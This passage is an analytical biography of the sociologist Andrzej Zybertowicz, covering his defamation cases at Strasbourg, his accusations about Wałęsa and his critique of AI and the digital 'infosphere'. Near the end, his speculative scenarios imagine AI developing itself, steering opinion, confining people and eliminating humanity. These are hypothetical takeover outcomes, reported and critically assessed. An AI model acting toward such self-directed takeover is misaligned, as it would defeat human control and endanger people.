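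The case depended on the difference between a fact and an interpretation, which Zybertowicz had analysed as a theorist in 1995. In January 2017 the Strasbourg court found that Poland had violated his freedom of expression and awarded him 3,915 euros for financial loss and 2,000 for moral harm, plus costs, according to the summary by Nowicki (2017), *Zybertowicz (nr 1 i nr 2) przeciwko Polsce*. The court considered his sentence about Michnik neither a plain statement of fact nor a pure value judgement, and thought that readers could take it as his interpretation of Michnik's public stance. The Polish courts should therefore have asked whether his many quotations gave the interpretation a reasonable basis, but they had not. They had also paid too little attention to the public debate in which he was speaking. The Strasbourg court did not find that Michnik actually held the view Zybertowicz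 had attributed to him.

He lost the other case on the same day. On 11 January 2008 *Rzeczpospolita* had published an article about the lawsuits against him, which by then included two from other plaintiffs. Zybertowicz remarked that it was interesting who had sued him so far: "two agents and one their fierce defender", in the legal database Lexploria's translation. In Polish public life "agent" usually means a secret collaborator of the communist services. Michnik, the supposed defender, sued again in March.

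The Warsaw courts ruled for Michnik, and in March 2010 the appeal court raised the payment to charity from 1,000 złoty to 10,000. This time Zybertowicz refused to publish the apology. Michnik published it himself with the court's permission and demanded more than 23,000 złoty from Zybertowicz to cover the cost.

In *Sprawa Zybertowicz przeciwko Polsce (nr 2)* (2017), the Strasbourg court found no violation. Nowicki explained that the judges accepted the remark was a statement of fact, which needs a solid basis even in a heated debate. The Polish courts had considered the public debate this time and had carefully examined Michnik's statements, in which he criticised the lustration law but never defended either of the two men. The Polish judges had noted that a more general wording would have been acceptable criticism. Zybertowicz was free to attack Michnik's position on lustration, but he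 had turned a political disagreement into an accusation about particular people.

### Wałęsa and the Round Table

Two weeks after the Strasbourg judgments, Zybertowicz made a stronger accusation about Lech Wałęsa, the former leader of Solidarity and president of Poland from 1990 to 1995. Experts had just attributed the signature of an SB informer code-named "Bolek" to Wałęsa, who denied having been an informer. Zybertowicz said there were many signs that Wałęsa had been entangled in collaboration with the SB in the 1980s and 1990s as well. Dziennik.pl pointed out that the SB had ceased to exist in 1990 and asked in its headline whether he had misspoken or blundered.

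Taken literally, the remark could apply at most to the first months of the 1990s. Zybertowicz may have meant ties with former officers, since he had long argued that their networks outlived the service, but that is a different accusation and needs its own evidence. The Bolek files date from the 1970s, so even if Wałęsa signed them, they don't show what he did as leader of Solidarity or as president.

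Another quarrel broke out early in 2019, around the thirtieth anniversary of the Round Table talks. Thirty-seven former oppositionists said that a remark by Zybertowicz had offended them. They demanded 50,000 złoty and paid apologies in four daily newspapers and on internet portals. In an open letter dated 1 March 2019 (*List otwarty do Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich dr Adama Bodnara*), his wife, Katarzyna Zybertowicz, asked the ombudsman to intervene. She argued that he had not made the remark in any media outlet and had named none of the 37, that others had often distorted his words, and that the cost of the apologies alone would force an ordinary citizen into court. She thought his opponents should debate him rather than try to ruin him financially.

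She also described how other critics had treated him. The economist Leszek Balcerowicz had said that if Duda had any decency and sense, he would throw Zybertowicz out, and the sociologist Krzysztof Podemski had called Zybertowicz one of the "black sheep" of their profession. When a journalist asked Wałęsa what he would do with people who brought up his alleged past as an agent, he had answered that one would have to shoot them. She took this as a threat to her husband, though by her own account Wałęsa was talking about his accusers in general.

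Katarzyna Zybertowicz did not quote the disputed remark, and she wrote before her husband had received the formal demand, so her letter does not show whether the 37 had good grounds for offence or how the dispute ended. The first Strasbourg judgment gives some support to her complaint about people who sue when they could argue, but the second is harder to reconcile with her statement that her husband insults nobody and presents his views factually.

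He had already given opposition veterans reason to take offence by writing, with Łoś, that the secret services influenced the choice of Solidarity's delegates to the Round Table. The talks are still a sensitive subject. Polskie Radio's *Poland's fight over the table that ended communism* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the actress Joanna Szczepkowska, who had announced the end of communism on state television in 1989, condemned the dismantling of the historic table under Nawrocki. It also reports that Tusk, prime minister again, called the episode an irony of history, recalling that he had opposed the talks as a young activist while the Kaczyński brothers had been among their architects.

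Both of the politicians Zybertowicz advised between 2007 and 2010 had therefore helped to make the settlement he distrusted. This is consistent with his thesis, since the services may have influenced the choice of only some delegates. But the thesis then requires a way to distinguish the delegates the services favoured from those who got in regardless.

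## The turn to digital technology and artificial intelligence

In 2015, the year Duda became president, Zybertowicz published *Samobójstwo Oświecenia?* ("Suicide of the Enlightenment?") with Maciej Gurtowski, Katarzyna Tamborska, Mateusz Trawiński and Jan Waszewski. The 522-page book is about how, in the terms of its subtitle, neuroscience and new technologies lay waste to the human world. He has returned to the subject of technology in books, lectures and interviews ever since. Zybertowicz is not known to have explained why he took it up, so most links to his earlier work are inferred from his writing.

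### *Samobójstwo Oświecenia?*

The book attacks the belief that more knowledge always makes people better off. Magala (2016), in *Im mądrzej, tym głupiej* ("The cleverer, the more foolish"), wrote that the authors wanted to subject this belief to lustration. Zybertowicz warned that people may lose the ability to understand their own fate, which is what he meant by the suicide of the Enlightenment, and that in the extreme case humanity may perish.

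Waszewski and Zybertowicz argued that neuroscience could change the "architecture of our consciousness". They thought that neuromarketing, the use of brain research in selling, might create artificial needs and so give whoever satisfied them control over large populations. Magala, a sympathetic reader who had attended the same doctoral classes as Zybertowicz in Poznań, still noticed that their case relied mainly on arguments about moral traditions and people's growing solidarity with some animals, neither of which shows that anyone can program needs. Gurtowski advised sociologists in his chapter to accept the advance of neuroscience and use it.

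Magala found the chapter on automation more serious. Zybertowicz accepted the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that civilisation advances by letting people rely on routines they need not think about, but he worried that automated processes were displacing ones that people had consciously controlled. He called a networked computer the first tool more powerful than its user. This makes sense only if he meant power over the user, since a crane is also stronger than its operator. He then asked whether some kinds of thought or human contact are so central to humanity that nobody should automate them.

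Magala thought the logical conclusion was to slow both technology and the growth of knowledge. The authors also wanted scholars to take Christianity seriously, especially its view of the human being, because they thought a society could not keep its moral bearings without religion. Zybertowicz's proposal to strip science of its sacred status recalls his refusal in 1995 to call natural science simply truer than other knowledge. But his warnings about neuroscience depend on what its methods can do to people, and he needs ordinary scientific evidence to establish that.

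The link with the secret services is looser. Magala placed the book among works by sociologists who wanted to free democracy from corporate cynicism and from "the grip of the secret services", a phrase that echoes the title of Zybertowicz's 1993 book. Waszewski wrote a chapter on the evolution of surveillance, and Trawiński analysed American documents released by WikiLeaks. Zybertowicz suggested that the crisis of democracy might come down to the people's inability to control elites, which is close to his older argument about hidden actors. These links suggest continuity in his interests, but they don't show why he changed subject.

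### From "cyber-free" institutions to a moratorium

On 10 October 2017 Zybertowicz told a panel at the Cybersec conference in Kraków that society needed "cyber-free social institutions". EUobserver reported that he surprised some of the audience. The phrase fits the question he asked in 2015 about what people should not automate.

In an interview that the Italian daily *La Repubblica* published on 19 June 2020 under the title "Dear supporters of the Enlightenment, you have lost. Now it's our turn", he went further and proposed a moratorium on technological acceleration. According to Dziennik.pl, he compared the world to a car speeding along a winding road and said it had to stop.

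The image and the proposal have different implications. A moratorium on acceleration, taken literally, would let technology go on changing as fast as it did in 2020, just as a car that stops accelerating keeps its speed, while stopping the car would mean halting change altogether. Zybertowicz did not settle on either meaning when he later spoke of a slowdown.

That November he joined a debate in Łódź on whether new technologies would save or destroy us. Instytut Nowej Europy's *Notatka z II Forum Geopolitycznego w Łodzi* (2020) described him as an adviser to both Duda and the head of the BBN. It also concluded that the pandemic had made it easier for large companies to monitor their employees.

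Zybertowicz explained in more detail why he objected to techno-enthusiasm, his term for uncritical faith in new technology, in Science in Poland's *Techno-enthusiasm is probably the most dangerous of modern ideologies, says sociologist* (2021). He thought it dangerous because techno-enthusiasts speed up the changes that will harm them. In his view, they see the smartphone as a tool but end up serving it. He expected a small group of "cyber-lords" to gather wealth, knowledge and influence while billions of people stayed attached to their phones.

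He predicted that automation would hit the middle class first, even though many of its members are techno-enthusiasts. Companies would hand most white-collar work to algorithms, and only the most creative or best-connected employees could count on stable jobs. He answered the usual objection that new technology creates new professions by citing the economist Robert Skidelsky's argument that the old jobs may disappear well before the new ones arrive, and that unrest in the meantime can destabilise a society. He expected protests probably stronger than those of the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century, and wanted states to act in advance.

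His comments on Covid-19 were less convincing. When many people praised digital technology for making remote work and online shopping possible during the pandemic, Zybertowicz replied that the digital revolution and the increased mobility that came with it had helped turn a regional epidemic into a global one. Influenza spread around the world in 1918 without computers, so the digital part of this explanation needs more support than he gave it. He argued more convincingly that information overload and extreme messages promoted by algorithms had fed fear and conspiracy theories.

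In the same interview he called himself a "techno-realist". He said that techno-sceptics wanted to fight technology, while he wanted to use intelligent means to prevent the bad effects of its uncontrolled development. He praised rules proposed by the American lawyer Frank Pasquale, under which robots should support human work instead of displacing it, and bots should identify themselves as machines. He added that even a sensible rule has no effect unless some group has an interest in carrying it out.

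Such rules are compatible with a moratorium if it is meant to give governments time to write them. The label "realist" is harder to defend if it also means someone who proposes what can be done. Stopping the acceleration of technology would require rival states and companies to hold back together, and Zybertowicz has repeatedly explained why they won't.

### *Cyber kontra real* and the Great Slowdown

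He developed this position in *Cyber kontra real. Cywilizacja w techno-pułapce* ("Cyber versus the real: civilisation in a techno-trap"), his 2022 interview book with Jarema Piekutowski, which Rosińska reviewed. Most parts of the argument are familiar from other critics of the internet, several of whom the two men cite. Zybertowicz's own contribution is to connect these parts in a loop that societies cannot easily leave.

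The loop begins because Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Google earn more money the longer people look at a screen. Their algorithms favour brutal messages because these hold attention. People grow more polarised. They also meet and talk less, so they become worse at reading one another's emotions and at working together. Digital tools thus damage the infosphere, the environment of information and communication in which people form their beliefs. A society with a damaged infosphere cannot agree on what is harming it, so it cannot agree to restrain the companies responsible. These companies, which Rosińska described as standing behind a one-way mirror, also know far more about their users than the users know about them.

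The mirror can be compared to the informers Zybertowicz had studied, since in both cases a hidden party holds the knowledge. This comparison is an inference, and it is limited because Poles under martial law suspected that someone was listening and became wary, whereas in 2015 Zybertowicz described internet users as half-voluntarily selling their privacy.

He made one connection to the older research himself. Asked why the West had not stopped Vladimir Putin before the invasion of Ukraine, he gave three reasons. The first was agents and corruption, the second was economic, and the third was the poisoned infosphere, in which some people saw the situation clearly but could not build a consensus with others. He also told stories of politicians so overloaded by the internet that they could not take in what experts told them. With three proposed causes, the war is weak evidence for any one of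 them, and Western governments also misjudged Hitler in the 1930s, before social media existed.

Zybertowicz also looked beyond technology for the causes of political problems. He wondered whether liberal democracy was in crisis because Western countries had exceeded the right level of ethnic, cultural and religious diversity. He also approved of some digital systems. He was pleased that Germans were surprised by how far Poland had digitised its services, and that some had asked after deadly floods why they had no alerts like the Polish ones.

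In this book the moratorium became the "Great Slowdown". Zybertowicz wanted humanity to have time to work out what was happening to the world, and said that liberal democracy would otherwise decline. He wanted fixed limits on development, at least for a period of recovery, without ending it altogether. He compared these to the limits of human memory or the hardness of bones. He argued that if people move too many such limits at once, other processes fall out of step and everyone understands even less.

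He doubted that persuasion would bring about the slowdown, because he thought humanity was not enlightened enough to reach a consensus through scientific analysis and democratic negotiation. He thought people would sober up only after somebody used AI to start an "irresponsible little war" that killed a larger share of people than the coronavirus had.

This is the weakest step in the argument, because people would have to interpret the disaster through the same poisoned infosphere that had kept them from seeing the danger. In 2021 Zybertowicz himself said that digital overload made it harder for people to respond rationally to the pandemic. He would need to explain why a worse shock should make them more rational instead of more frightened and divided.

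Rosińska, who works on countering disinformation, found the idea of slowing down rational but thought it seemed much more far-fetched when one asked who would control it and with whose consent. She thought competition in space technology might be the greatest obstacle to it. She also wished for practical advice for individuals and societies. Zybertowicz placed his hope in conscience, which he described as a warning device built into the human mind. Rosińska preferred to call him an enthusiast for human beings, perhaps an excessive one, because he believed that conscience could still make technology serve people.

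### Michalewski's objections

Maciej Michalewski, who runs the recruitment-software company Element, watched a recorded lecture by Zybertowicz in 2024 and answered it point by point in *AI*, a polemic on the company's website. Michalewski has a commercial interest in the automation he defends, and he reproduced Zybertowicz's statements only "more or less accurately", so the wording of the lecture is less certain than its general argument.

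In Michalewski's paraphrase, Zybertowicz said that at least 10% of researchers saw a serious risk of AI eliminating humans, and added that no aircraft manufacturer would release a model with a 10% risk of catastrophe. Michalewski objected that nobody knew who had calculated the risk or how, and said he thought it could not be calculated. If the paraphrase is right, Zybertowicz also confused the share of researchers who worry about a disaster with the probability of the disaster, and the comparison with aircraft depends on that probability. But even if the risk cannot be calculated, that is no reason to treat AI as safe.

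Michalewski's moral objection was that slower progress leads to preventable deaths. He wrote that techno-pessimism meant looking at a child dying of cancer and admitting that "we are not doing everything we can" because of frightening visions of the future. This is a serious objection to a general slowdown, though Zybertowicz could exempt medicine. In a later essay he imagined a good future in which people use genetics to treat diseases instead of enhancing elites. But he has also said that development can't proceed in too many fields at once, and he has not explained which fields would have to wait.

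Michalewski also disagreed with Zybertowicz about history, arguing that people had always managed to keep dangerous technology from destroying humanity. He cited the risk analysis before the first nuclear test and the precautions in virus laboratories. Someone at the lecture had asked Zybertowicz twice why he was so pessimistic about controlling AI when humanity manages to control biological weapons. According to Michalewski, Zybertowicz answered by talking about chemical weapons, which are easier to control because poison gas does not multiply.

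The question deserved a better answer, though the examples only partly support Michalewski's own position. Laboratories control viruses through strict procedures that slow the work down, and he admitted that these sometimes fail, yet he wanted oversight of AI to be as light as possible. He had a stronger reply to Zybertowicz on the idea, which he also attributed to the lecture, that a catastrophe of the right size would teach humanity to slow down. Wars had been such catastrophes in almost every century, he wrote, and people had learned nothing from them. This argument is hard to reconcile with his confidence that the instinct for self-preservation makes people cautious.

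Michalewski replied that the Church and the dictatorships of Hitler and Stalin had poisoned the infosphere far worse, because they killed people who tried to correct the record. Today anyone may publish a correction. Zybertowicz, however, holds that people can fail to reach a common view even when they speak freely, because the platforms reward whatever divides them. Michalewski assumed that corrections catch up with falsehoods, which is an empirical question.

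Zybertowicz replied on the social network X, and Michalewski answered him there, according to Element's update dated 6 June 2024. In September, Dziennik.pl introduced Zybertowicz as co-author of another book, *AI Eksploracja* ("AI Exploration"), in an interview headlined "AI is destroying our life".

He was less absolute in a lecture in Skierniewice the following March. Wójcik-Brzezińska (2025) reported in *Prof. Zybertowicz w Skierniewicach* that he warned that algorithms were stealing childhood and threatening Polish culture. According to the headline, he also called on people to cut off the techno-enthusiasts' oxygen. But he ended hopefully, saying that AI could be a tool of emancipation, but only if people first regained power over algorithms.

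### Three scenarios for the century

In *Czym jest i będzie XXI wiek w dziedzinie nowych technologii* ("What the twenty-first century is and will be in new technologies"), Zybertowicz assigned rough probabilities to future scenarios. The essay appeared in issue 500 of the weekly *Teologia Polityczna Co Tydzień*. The editors celebrated that issue and the weekly's tenth birthday on 12 January, according to Teologia Polityczna's *Urodziny „Teologii Politycznej Co Tydzień”*. He most likely published the essay in late 2025 or the first days of 2026, because its scenarios begin in 2025 and 500 weekly issues take a little over nine and a half years.

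Zybertowicz began with the infosphere, which he thought information technology had degraded so far that civilisation had lost the ability to recognise and solve its own problems. He called the digital revolution the first great upheaval in history that actively makes it hard for people to understand it. He added that a few people could still sketch a diagnosis, even though institutions could not. That exception lets him explain how he can see the problem, but it also makes his thesis hard to test, since he can treat anyone who disagrees as impaired by the degraded infosphere.

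| Scenario | His estimate | 2025–2040 | 2040–2060 | 2060–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A painful path to human well-being | About 3% | Disasters with millions of victims discredit techno-enthusiasm; states sign a treaty on AI | Regulation cuts Big Tech's profits; recession and mass unemployment follow | Corrected AI helps people make long-term forecasts |
| Digital and AI authoritarianism | About 60% | China exports "digital Leninism"; the United States adapts it in the name of security | AI steers opinion; cyberwars black out parts of Europe | Booms and regional collapses alternate; the rich build enclaves |
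| The end or dehumanisation of humanity | No figure, but well above the first | Companies block regulation while states race; neural implants erode identity | AI develops itself and confines people to "mental reserves" | AI eliminates the species or absorbs what is left of it |

The first scenario resembles the Great Slowdown, and again shocks bring about changes that argument cannot. After wars, epidemics and financial crashes, decision-makers adopt what he calls "objective diagnosis", a surprising term for a constructivist, and regulate technology firmly. In the second scenario, nobody can tell any longer whether the rulers are oligarchs or AI models fighting one another behind the scenes. This uncertainty about who governs recalls his work on the secret services, although he does not mention it.

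Zybertowicz acknowledged that the probabilities and dates were subjective, and he gave no method for reaching them. The figures therefore show how pessimistic he is, but they are little guide to how likely the events are. He said that nobody could rationally estimate the probability of the third scenario, the end or dehumanisation of humanity, but he offered the three scenarios as his answer to what the century will be. If they cover every possibility, the first two leave about 37% for the third. If they don't, he has left out futures that may have a better than 3% chance, such as a mixed outcome in which some democracies regulate AI reasonably well and others do not.

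Each scenario also combines dozens of events, such as a United Nations treaty in 2035 and the disappearance of the Russian Federation, and every added event makes the whole sequence less likely. The 60% figure can therefore only apply to the broad outline of the second scenario, and the dates are best read as illustrations.

In the second and third scenarios, technology companies resist regulation throughout. They lose their monopoly only in the first, through antitrust cases in the European Union and the United States and pressure from citizens' movements.

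Zybertowicz ended by asking how people would remember the century. He thought that humanity, if it had a future and still remembered anything, would probably look back on a time of extraordinary degradation and moral blindness from which it had somehow escaped. This conflicts with his own estimates, in which the authoritarian future was twenty times as likely as recovery. People also survive to remember the century in that future, but nobody has escaped by 2100.
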